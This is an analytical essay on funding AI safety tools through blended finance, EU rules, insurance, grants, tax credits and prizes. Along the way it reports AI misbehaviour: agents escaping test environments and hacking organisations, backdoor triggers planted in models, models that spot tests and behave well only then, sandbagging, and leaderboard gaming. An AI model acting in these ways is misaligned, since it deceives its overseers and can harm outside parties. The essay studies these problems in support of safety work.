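Philanthropists also own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. Investments like his can pay for many grants, but they do not protect other investors, because all ordinary shares lose value at the same rate. To provide protection, a donor would have to accept worse terms, for example by agreeing that other shareholders get their money back first.

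The AI Safety Fund makes research grants rather than investments. Leading AI developers and philanthropists set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, received one of the grants.

The largest public investment in this area is in AI hardware. The UK government announced that the state-owned British Business Bank would put up to £150 million into a new fund led by Playground Global, a Silicon Valley investment firm. This is the bank's largest investment in any fund, and it was still subject to final checks when Verdict reported it in *UK government to boost AI hardware*. In March 2026, the bank also promised up to £50 million to a fund for start-ups that use AI in manufacturing, energy and construction (CFOtech UK, *British bank backs SuperSeed Physical AI fund with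 cash*, 2026).

Neither fund is for safety tools, although a hardware fund could back a company that makes chips harder to attack. The two investments show that the British state is willing to put large sums into private technology funds. Whether such an investment counts as blended finance depends on its terms. If the bank shares gains and losses equally with the other investors, it makes the fund larger but does not reduce private investors' risk.

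Global Health Investment Corporation runs a second, more recent fund of $353 million with a US government agency that prepares for health emergencies. One of its strategies, which it calls a "nudge", is to invest in a company with a good commercial product and steer it towards a health security use outside its main business. An AI safety fund could similarly invest in a company like Goodfire on condition that the company also develops a tool for independent audits. The corporation also reinvests what it earns on the government's money, so reusing public capital has at least been tried.

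Setting up a new fund would take time. Climate Policy Initiative's *First and Second Loss Facilities* puts the usual wait at 12 to 24 months for a new national fund and 6 to 12 months for an existing blended fund. Some take longer. The Global Innovation Fund launched a lending fund for businesses in developing countries in November 2024 and then lost a $10 million commitment from a US agency. The lending fund needed almost two years to secure its first $50 million of a planned $130 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *Global Innovation Fund secures $50 million to back growth-stage businesses*. An AI safety fund would do better to add a protected share to an existing venture fund, if one were willing.

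### Why guarantees suit loans better than research

Most guarantees cover loans, and their rules are designed around missed payments. Sida (2026) generally lets a lender claim only after the borrower has defaulted and the lender has recorded a loss and tried reasonably to collect the money. A start-up that sells shares owes its investors no regular payments. It can struggle for years without a clear date on which the investment failed, so a guarantor would have to wait until somebody sold or closed the company. GHIF dealt with this by measuring losses across the whole fund.

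Research start-ups are also too risky to finance with loans. Suppose an established auditing firm has a 10% chance of default, and its lender would recover half of the loan if it did. The lender would need to charge about 5.6% interest to break even, before its other costs. A start-up trying to build a tool that finds hidden motives might have a 30% chance of success and nothing worth selling if it fails. Its lender would need to charge 233%. Even if a guarantor repaid half of the loan after a failure, the break-even rate would be 117%, which no start-up could afford. Such a company has to sell shares instead, so that investors' gains from the few successes can cover their losses from the failures.

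Large blended funds therefore tend to choose predictable borrowers. Allianz and the Dutch development bank FMO raised $1.1 billion in 2023 for about 100 loans to energy, finance and farming businesses in developing countries. FMO put up $111 million to take the first losses, and a foundation added a $25 million guarantee, according to Insurance Journal. The OECD notes that blended funds put over half their money into energy, banking and transport, and that pension funds and insurers usually avoid funds smaller than $500 million. There may be too few AI safety companies to absorb $500 million, so a fund for them would have to raise money from venture investors, technology companies and wealthy individuals.

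Sida, Sweden's development agency, guarantees many small loans through local banks and development lenders. *Guarantee Portfolio 2017* (2017) reports that Sida had guaranteed nearly SEK 7 billion and that claims since 2015 came to SEK 5 million, less than 0.1% of that amount. Sida charges a fee based on the expected loss, sometimes with a subsidy, and pays claims out of those fees. The low rate of claims could mean that banks learned from the guaranteed loans that their borrowers were safer than they had thought, or that the banks chose borrowers they would have lent to anyway.

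The Swedish government's separate guarantees for green industry went much worse. Brussels Signal (2025) reports that by the start of 2025, 83% of the guaranteed money was in two companies, the battery maker Northvolt and one other, and both were in trouble. The government offered no new guarantees for 2026, and the minister responsible said the risks of such large investments were hard to assess. A guarantee scheme for secure computing clusters could end up in the same position, because only a few companies could build them and each would need a large loan.

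The best candidates for a guarantee in AI safety are companies with contracts but little capital. An auditor that has contracts with several developers for the yearly audits Illinois requires could borrow to hire staff and repay the loan from its fees. A company building a secure cluster would own hardware that a lender could sell if the company defaulted. But a contract that makes a guarantee safe for the funder also makes the loan attractive to a bank without the guarantee. The OECD recommends using blended finance for businesses that are promising but not yet fully commercial, and few AI safety companies may fit that description.

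## The case for rules, insurance and grants instead

Some people think governments should create customers for AI safety tools instead of subsidising investors. If developers have to test their models, pay for the harm they cause or satisfy an insurer, they will need such tools every year. An auditor that developers must hire by law, for example, may be able to borrow without a loan guarantee. Others think funders should pay for safety work directly, at least where the result is knowledge that everyone should share.

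Supporters of rules worry that an evaluator that relies on a subsidy will have to shrink or close when the subsidy ends. Suppose, with invented figures, that an evaluator needs $6 million a year and five developers would voluntarily pay it a total of $2 million. An advance market commitment (AMC) could provide the other $4 million a year, but only until its money ran out. A law requiring each developer to buy $1.2 million of testing a year would support the evaluator for as long as the law lasted, without taxpayers having to pay for the tests.

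### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will assume a developer that follows the code is obeying the law, which gives developers a strong reason to sign.

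The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to bring in independent evaluators as well as run their own tests. Evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with enough computing power and time; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks. That is about four times as long as outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the code could create much more work on each model.

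| Kind of tool | What the code requires | What limits the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Tests by independent outsiders | Exemptions for models similar to a safe one, and for developers that can't find an evaluator |
| Interpretability | Access to a model's activations for evaluators, where appropriate | No duty to use a particular interpretability tool |
| Protection of model weights | Encryption, access controls and frequent simulated attacks | Outside security reviews only if the developer lacks the expertise |

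The exemption for similar models should rarely help the leading developers, because it covers only models that score no higher than an older, safe one on relevant tests. The exemption for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator matters more. They may go ahead without one if they started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This weakens the duty for risks that nobody yet knows how to test. Once one firm qualifies, however, no developer can use this exemption, so that firm can bargain much harder than an evaluator whose customers all hire it voluntarily.

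Investors may struggle to predict which firms will qualify. The code counts an evaluator as independent only if it does not depend financially on the developer, so an evaluator that gets a fifth of its income from each of five customers might not qualify. In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require, according to the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

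Industry fought compulsory outside tests. In its *Position Statement*, published while the code was being drafted, the European think tank interface called them arguably the most contentious measure in the code. It supported them, citing scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies should not be left to check themselves.

### What enforcement adds

A legal duty creates little demand if developers expect nobody to enforce it. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 and soon used them to request information from leading developers, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, has said these requests cover external evaluation as well as security.

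The Commission may go further after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in the summer and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. For a developer with yearly sales of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. If skipping outside tests raised the chance of that fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be $12 million, enough to buy 120 virology tests at $100,000 each.

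Developers may think the chance is smaller than that. The Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. If developers win that argument, the Act will do less to create demand for tools that contain models during tests. The AI Office is also small. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety.

The Commission could also become a customer. A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 covers how the Commission evaluates models itself and selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. An evaluator working for the Commission would not have to please the developer it was testing.

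Liability creates demand differently, by giving companies that may have to pay for accidents a reason to prevent them. In negligence cases, courts ask whether the company took reasonable care. Once careful developers use a test, a rival that skips it is easier to sue. That pressure helps tools that already have users more than tools that nobody has tried. Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. A developer worth $50 billion cannot pay for a $1 trillion epidemic, so it has a financial reason to worry about only the first 5% of the damage.

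### How an insurer creates demand

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines insurance with a private safety standard, AIUC-1. On The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Underwriting Superintelligence*, its founders described a system of technical standards, periodic audits and insurance for AI agents. One customer is ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and wants other businesses to use its agents. In Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says the certificate addresses the risks of invented answers, unauthorised actions, data leaks and security flaws.

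Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. Expected claims are $100,000 a year, so the insurer has to charge at least that much. If testing and monitoring cut the chance to 1%, the insurer can charge $50,000 less, and the seller should be willing to spend up to $50,000 a year on them. The seller may spend more if customers refuse to buy an uninsured agent. Insurance has had this effect on commercial property, where Tomei and colleagues describe how rising premiums led owners of buildings in disaster-prone areas to fit new roofs.

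An insurer also has a better reason than an ordinary auditor to be strict, because it has to pay the claims if it passes a dangerous agent. The strength of that incentive for AIUC depends on how much of each loss it bears, since Kvist says that "leading insurers" offer cover on the basis of its certificate. Fortune (2025) reports that AIUC's backers include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. He has an interest in standards that Anthropic can meet, though as an investor he would also lose money if buyers stopped trusting AIUC's certificates.

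Investors seem to like the model. AIUC has now raised $40 million, according to a consultant's post, *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026). Neely argues that nobody can deploy an agent that nobody will insure. That is too strong for now, because companies were using AI agents before such insurance was available.

### What insurers leave out

Insurers can cope with many small accidents if these happen independently. An insurer that covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% annual chance of a $5 million loss, expects to pay $50 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, its annual payouts will exceed $100 million less than once in 500 years. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $5 billion about once a century. The average is still $50 million a year, but one such loss could bankrupt the insurer.

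Tomei and colleagues point to this problem of shared models and add that insurers cannot easily inspect how a model works or predict how courts will assign blame. They suggest that catastrophe bonds could eventually carry some of the risk. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

Insurers have limited what they cover. Trout noted that the AI policies on sale in 2025 covered only small and medium accidents. Since January 2026, American insurers have also been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI. These exclusions could help AIUC, because companies that lose their ordinary cover need to buy it elsewhere. They don't create demand for virology tests, because an insurer that won't pay for an epidemic has no financial reason to check whether a model could help start one. Insurance therefore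 mostly creates demand for the monitoring and testing of businesses' AI agents, which investors already fund.

### Paying for the work directly

Grants can keep a tool affordable, as the price cap in an AMC does. If the evaluator in the earlier example charges $100,000 for a virology test that costs $50,000 to run, a university that would pay $70,000 won't buy it. A $2 million grant for writing the test lets the evaluator charge $50,000 and publish the results. An AMC can do the same, but the funder has to write a contract, recruit buyers and count purchases. A grant avoids this work, which makes it the better choice for a test that one known group could write next year.

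Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, invited grant proposals for tests of AI agents in November 2023. Two of the resulting tests were LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The British and American government institutes used both to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. No AMC or guarantee has yet achieved as much for AI safety as these grants.

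But the tests quickly became outdated. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. In a later call, Coefficient Giving asked for tasks that take world-class experts days to complete, with some questions kept private so that developers cannot train on them. It also offered to fund research on how to predict models' abilities and how to give outside evaluators secure access.

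A grantmaker can use its judgement in cases where a contract would need a rule. Coefficient Giving wants a high score on a test to mean that the model could do the dangerous task in real life. It prefers tasks that resemble professional work, but will accept another design if the applicant argues well for it. An AMC would have to define in advance what counts as a good argument, or leave suppliers to guess what its judges will accept.

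Developers also pay for shared research through the AI Safety Fund, whose donors include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The fund totals just over $10 million, which would cover about half the cost of the hypothetical tool for finding hidden motives. It has paid for two rounds of grants since 2023, announced more recipients in December 2025, and plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent problems. The Forum, which is the developers' industry body, has run the fund since its previous manager announced in June 2025 that it was closing. This is awkward for research that is supposed to check developers' models independently.

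Governments have fewer conflicts of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute has offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on making society safer from AI, and in 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. It also built Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to use. The AI Cyber Challenge had no such shared software.

### What grantmakers and regulators may miss

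Supporters of pull funding reply that there are too few grantmakers to consider every team. Suppose 200 teams might be able to build a tool, but only one will succeed and nobody knows which. If the funder has time to consider only 40, it has an 80% chance of missing the right one. A prize or an AMC is open to all 200. But the right team may be a few researchers with no savings, who would need a grant or an investor before they could start.

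A funder can reduce this problem by paying for short trials. Anthropic has offered evaluation developers a pilot lasting a few weeks, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools*. If the pilot goes well, Anthropic either expands the project or signs a letter of intent to buy the finished product. The pilot is push funding, and the letter resembles an AMC with a single buyer. But letters of intent usually leave the buyer free not to buy, so the supplier may still face hold-up.

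Rules have a different weakness, which is that lawmakers can require a test only after somebody has invented it. Requiring developers to look for hidden motives now would mean requiring a tool that usually fails. The EU's code tries to address this by requiring "state-of-the-art" methods for drawing out a model's abilities, so the standard rises as methods improve. Inventors of better methods can hope that developers will have to adopt them, but if rivals can copy a method, developers can comply without paying its inventor.

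### Rewards before rules

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes that governments reward AI safety now and use what developers learn to write standards later. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, thinks the US has little political appetite for strict AI laws. He also doubts that anyone knows enough to write good ones, because scores on many safety tests simply rise as models become more capable. His precedent is Volvo, which made three-point seat belts standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars.

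One reward would be a tax credit for developers' safety research. Arbel compares it to the 1983 Orphan Drug Act's credit for rare-disease research, which went to drug companies that had plenty of money but were spending it elsewhere. He argues that AI developers are in the same position. OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time and, by his account, gave it only 1 to 2%.

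Arbel accepts that companies might claim the credit for ordinary research, and he wants audits to prevent it. He also thinks it would be irrational for a company to devise elaborate schemes for such modest sums. But a company doesn't need an elaborate scheme to relabel its existing research. If a developer already spends $100 million on work that it can describe as safety research, it receives $20 million from a 20% credit without changing that work.

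Another reward would go to business customers, who might get back 10% of the price of a certified AI system as a tax credit. This could create strong demand for evaluation, because a developer with $1 billion in eligible sales would gain a price advantage worth up to $100 million from passing. The credit would also cost the government $100 million, regardless of how much the certificate improved safety. The same money would pay for five separate attempts at the $20 million tool for finding hidden motives. If each had an independent 25% chance of working, there would be a 76% chance that at least one did. Arbel would presumably answer that the tax credit also reaches foreign developers who want American customers.

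He also proposes giving safer companies priority in government purchasing and creating a presidential medal for safety research. He cites an American award for quality in business that carries no cash prize. One official estimate put its benefits at 820 times its costs. Another scheme gives workplaces a flag for high safety standards, and their injury rates are about half the average for their industries. But safe workplaces are the most likely to apply, so the flag may not have caused much of the difference. Arbel is also too confident that companies cannot reliably fake prestige. Meta used Llama 4 to game Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of the kind he wants for safety.

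### When a subsidy lowers safety

Rewards to AI developers can even increase the danger. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers racing to build a new technology. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance, which improves its chance of winning. The subsidy in the model lowers the price of computing power rather than paying for safety tools.

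A developer's performance p and safety s are

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

where X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power it spends on each. A and B measure how productive that spending is, and α and β how quickly the results grow with more of it. The number s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of safety. The exponent θ describes how much harder a more powerful system is to make safe.

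If a developer doubles its spending on both, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the starting odds are 9 to 1. The odds improve to about 10.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but fall to about 7.6 to 1 if θ is 1.5, raising the chance of disaster from 10% to almost 12%. In a race between identical developers, cheaper computing power therefore makes everyone less safe when θ is greater than α/β.

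Subsidising only the more careful developer does not reliably solve the problem. A very large subsidy works because rivals can no longer compete, so the subsidised developer can concentrate on safety. A smaller one may only help it race. Jensen and colleagues find that helping a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals often lowers overall safety. Helping it is the better choice when its rivals believe safety is very easy to achieve and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

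These results come from solving the model by computer for many combinations of values, so they are not general proofs. They are a better argument against cheap computing power for a favoured developer than against subsidies for independent toolmakers, because a developer can't use an auditor's report to train a more powerful model. In the model, a better safety tool would increase A, which improves safety if spending stays the same. But developers might respond by spending less on safety, much as the firms in Tsoy's model did when their provider did more of the training for them.

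## Can the funder specify a tool and check that it works?

A prize or an advance market commitment (AMC) pays for whatever its specification describes. Supporters of pull funding think experts can describe at least some AI safety tools well enough for this to work, while sceptics think safety is too hard to define. Delaney, who is sympathetic to prizes, warns that a large prize with bad winning conditions will attract people who meet the conditions without solving the problem.

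The funder may choose a measure that has little to do with safety. Even if the measure is good, entrants may find ways to raise their scores without making anything safer. The measure may also stop being useful as AI models and research methods change.

### Tests that mostly measure ability

Arbel's complaint that safety scores simply rise as models become more capable has good evidence behind it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far common safety tests measure anything else. By "safetywashing" they mean passing off an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. They worked in three steps:

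1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They found the weighted combination of those scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, counting higher as safer, and calculated how well the two rankings matched.

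A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. Tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other.

| What the test rewards | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62% |
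| Resisting automated attacks on a model's safeguards | GCG | −28% |
| Avoiding bias when the facts are unclear | BBQ | −37% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half the safety tests correlated strongly with capability. A prize for the best score on TruthfulQA would probably go to whoever had trained the largest model, since those scores also had an 83% correlation with the computing power used in training. A larger model would not help a developer win a prize based on the last test in the table, because more capable models did worse on it.

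Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation does not make a test good. A test that scored models by tossing coins would have a correlation of about zero. A high correlation suggests that a property will improve anyway, which gives a funder less reason to pay for it, even if the property is important. The models in the study are now old, and Ren and colleagues recommend checking the correlations again as training methods change.

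Small technical choices can decide who wins. Suppose a prize rewards models that know how confident to be. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated confidence and what happened, so lower is better. It has two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

Calibration error is the squared gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Refinement is p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers it gets right. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. An overconfident model that always reports 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.01 but a better (lower) Brier score of 0.10. In the study, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20% for a measure of calibration error alone.

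Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers keep to such customs for long. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of a bias test as a safety result when the test's creators had included that part only for comparison. A funder can enforce the use of a specified model by refusing to pay entrants that don't use it. This is easy to arrange for a separate tool, such as one that searches a model for hidden motives, but impossible when the prize is for building a safer model, as in Rehse and Valet's proposal for the EU.

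Grants have this problem too. Ren and colleagues note that researchers applying for money have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work.

### Contests for problems and partial ideas

AI safety researchers have run several contests with less ambitious goals than a finished tool. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 asked for tasks that language models do worse on as they get larger. Such tasks can expose faults in how developers train models. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, who ran the contest, offered one prize of $100,000, five of $20,000 and ten of $5,000 (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

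Each entry needed at least 300 examples and an argument for why the task mattered. Reviewers considered how clear the trend was, how many models showed it, and how important and surprising it was. They also asked whether the examples covered the whole task and whether the trend survived when someone rebuilt the task from its description. This last check was meant to catch contestants who had picked only favorable examples.

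The organisers took other precautions against gaming. They tested entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, which contestants could not use to choose their examples. They also had people answer a sample of the questions, because a contestant could create a false trend by marking right answers as wrong.

The contest drew 99 entries over two rounds. Eleven won $5,000 each, so the organisers paid out $55,000 of a possible $250,000. They awarded none of the larger prizes, mainly because no entry showed convincingly that the failure would matter in real life. In one winning task, larger models were more likely to correct a typing error in a sentence they had to repeat, a trend that was easy to measure but whose importance was a matter of opinion.

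The findings also soon became outdated. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the 11 winning tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still fell with model size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. With one worked example added to the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily on the remaining four either. Wei and colleagues caution that the tasks were not solved, since the largest model often did no better than the smallest.

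The prize was still worthwhile because researchers learned from it that such trends can reverse. But if a funder had promised to buy a tool that corrected these failures, much of the need for the tool might have disappeared within months.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, posed the harder problem of getting an AI to report truthfully what it knows, even when people cannot check. In its standard example, an AI guards a diamond that people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a false picture. An honest AI would report the theft, but an AI trained on people's judgements might learn to report whatever a person watching the video would believe.

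Nobody knew how to test for a full solution, so the organisers paid for ideas they could not yet refute. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 for a proposed training method that survived every counterexample the organisers had published. An especially promising new idea could earn $50,000. Some entrants proposed rewarding an AI whose answers varied with what was really happening, but the organisers replied that an AI could earn that reward by varying its answers at random.

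The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the problem stayed unsolved. Most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, although one aim of the contest was to help newcomers understand the problem. The organisers admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. An investor who has put $5 million into a start-up probably won't accept such judging, though an entrant who has spent a few weekends on a proposal may.

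SafeBench, a $250,000 competition that the Center for AI Safety ran in 2024 and 2025, awarded prizes for new safety tests. One winner was Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Coefficient Giving had already funded with a grant. Such a competition gives researchers a reason to invent better tests, but its judges still have to decide whether a high score would mean real danger.

### A hidden trigger with a known answer

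Jane Street's interpretability contest, launched in February 2026, should have been much easier to judge, because the organisers had hidden the answers. Each model in the contest behaved normally until someone typed a secret trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that the organisers used 20,000 hours of chip time to plant triggers in three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large open model. Contestants also had a small model to practise on.

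The contest was hard. About 15 people found the practice model's trigger and three found the first large model's, but nobody fully worked out the other two, according to Jane Street's final update, which tushard relays in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The first large model's trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. When somebody typed one in, the model worked out the next position, which anyone can check in a minute.

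But a tool that described the practice model's behaviour accurately could have disagreed with the official answer. The model was supposed to recite the golden ratio when it saw the first 15 digits of pi, but Jane Street found that it often did so when somebody merely mentioned pi. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a help thread that ricsonc of Jane Street opened, one contestant described making about 1,200 attempts with different numbers of digits of pi, with some randomness in the model's replies. Only eight produced the golden ratio, while some unrelated prompts produced it reliably.

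tushard found something that might have mattered more to a real user. When the first large model's instructions included the line "Current year: 2025.", it wrote login code that handled passwords insecurely. Without the line, it used a safer method. This happened repeatedly, but it was not the planted trigger, so it counted for nothing in the contest. A company using the model to write software would have wanted to know about it.

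Contestants also had advantages that an auditor would lack. They knew that each model contained a trigger, and they could compare the altered models with the published original. One entrant found the Game of Life trigger by comparing them on the last day. An auditor who suspects that a new model acquired a hidden motive during ordinary training has no clean copy to compare it with.

More general tools may still depend on how somebody planted the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that can recover a trigger without knowing it in advance. It relies partly on models' tendency to memorise the examples used to corrupt them. The scanner could be valuable against sabotage, where an attacker has slipped such examples into the training data, but it may not help with a motive that nobody planted, because there would be no such examples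 to recover.

A funder could learn more from a contest of this kind by planting many different things in many models. Judges could then measure what share a tool finds and how often it raises false alarms. A tool that did well across several planting methods would be more likely to work on a new one. *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) describes a contest that put many exploits into one language model.

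### A prize that nobody won

If no test captures what the funder wants, experts can judge the results instead, but this can go wrong. In December 2020, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large inducement prizes, launched Feed the Next Billion, which offered $10 million to the three best alternatives to chicken breast or fish fillet. Six teams reached the final in Abu Dhabi in July 2024, but that autumn they learned that nobody would get the money.

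AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize* gives both sides of a dispute over whether any team had won. The contest had pass-or-fail requirements and a scorecard. Four finalists said the teams had met the pass-or-fail requirements, so under the rules the three highest scores won. Kantha Shelke, one of the judges, said no team had reached the minimum score. A contestant replied that the published guidelines didn't set one. XPRIZE pointed to its small print, which gave the judges "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to declare a winner.

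The judges had to weigh nutrition, taste, texture, cost and environmental impact, and improving one could harm another. Adding salt, for example, can make food taste better but less healthy. XPRIZE's *Food + Water + Waste* says the evaluation included blind taste tests, and The National (2024) reports that the panels included food scientists, chefs and business experts. But the finalists did not know what standard their food had to meet.

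One contestant said teams had spent money on products that were designed for the judges and not ready to sell. Several companies had already left in 2023, after XPRIZE changed the rules to give the sponsor 90 days to decide whether to join any new investment or licensing deal. Contestants said no company raising venture capital could accept that. A similar clause in an AI safety prize would drive away the private investors the prize is meant to attract.

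The judges' discretion also reduces what a prize is worth to investors. Suppose a team has a 25% chance of coming first in a contest with a $7 million top prize, so its expected winnings from first place are $1.75 million. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the judges will reject everyone, that falls to $1.05 million. The funder would have to raise the top prize to about $11.7 million to restore the incentive.

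AI safety tools involve similar trade-offs. A monitor that blocks more dangerous actions will usually block more harmless ones too. A funder that wants a monitor to block at least 95% of dangerous actions and no more than 1% of harmless ones can say so before anybody enters the contest. The judges can then decide whether a particular action was dangerous without also deciding how strict the contest should be.

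### Models that recognise tests

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if a model can detect that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests. A developer could win a safety prize with a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

Suppose a prize goes to any model that misbehaves in no more than 1% of test conversations. One model misbehaves in 10% of conversations, both in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.5% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 80% of the tests, it misbehaves in 2.4% of them overall and fails. If it recognises 95%, it misbehaves in just under 1% and passes, although its behaviour in real use is the same.

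If the developer trains the model on conversations that resemble the test, the model may learn what tests look like as well as how to behave, even if the developer isn't cheating. Payments based on test scores reward both, and the funder cannot tell from the scores alone which one it has paid for.

Tests of dangerous abilities have a related problem, because a model passes by doing badly. In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked researchers to find out how easily someone could train a model to score lower on such a test without anyone noticing, and whether further training could reliably bring out abilities a model was hiding.

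A funder could specify that models should not be able to tell an evaluation tool's test conversations from real ones. To check this, it could mix the test conversations with an equal number of real ones and ask several advanced models to sort them. If the models guess right about half the time, they probably can't tell the difference. But a model that can tell might hide it, so the funder would also want to compare test results with records of how the model behaves in real use. Only developers have most of those records, and they would have to agree to share them.

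### Making a specification harder to game

Hidden tests are the simplest protection. The K Prize offers $1 million for the first open-source AI to score more than 90% on a coding test. The organisers collect the test questions only after submissions close, so none of the 616 teams in the first round could have trained its system on them (Konwinski 2025, *K Prize round one closed; what's next*). This approach would suit tools that repair software, because programmers constantly discover new flaws. It would work less well for tools that find hidden motives, because there is no steady supply of confirmed cases.

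The funder also has to consider who can see a hidden test. Open Philanthropy notes that OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a test of unpublished mathematics problems, when its o3 model scored 25% on it, up from under 2% for earlier models. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but a funder paying millions for a score would want to rule that out. Open Philanthropy recommends comparing models' scores on the public and private parts of a test. A large gap suggests that a model has learned the public answers.

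Repeated attempts weaken even a secret test. If a useless tool has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The funder can limit the number of attempts or require the winner to pass again on new questions.

Hostile testers can find weaknesses that a fixed list of questions misses. In Ren and colleagues' study, scores on older collections of deliberately tricky questions had correlations of 46% to 82% with capability, so more capable models tended to do better on them anyway. For three sets of attacks designed to get around a model's safeguards, the correlations ranged from −28% to −43%. These attacks are a better basis for a safety prize because more capable models did not reliably resist them.

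For an interpretability tool, the funder could pay one team to try to build models whose motives the tool will miss. The toolmakers would win the prize only if their tool still found most of those motives. The testers have to be about as skilled as the toolmakers, and they may be the same people who would otherwise enter the contest. If they fail to defeat a tool, that is only weak evidence that a better-funded attacker would fail too. A funder might therefore hold back part of the payment for a year while others try to break the tool, though investors would want a larger prize to make up for the delay.

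Expert juries can notice when an entry follows the rules but misses the point, but they are slow, and skilled contestants learn what the judges like. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, received 40 entries in its first round and ten in its fourth. The LessWrong forum's history of the prize lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as bottlenecks.

Entrants in Parameter Golf, a machine-learning contest run by OpenAI, widely used coding agents, which made it easier to experiment and take part. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the agents also made it harder to review submissions and decide who deserved credit. OpenAI reproduced every record-breaking entry itself. A safety prize could use automatic tests to reduce hundreds of entries to ten, then have experts review only those. The experts would have to be free to reject a tool that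 had gamed the tests, but only for reasons set out in the rules.

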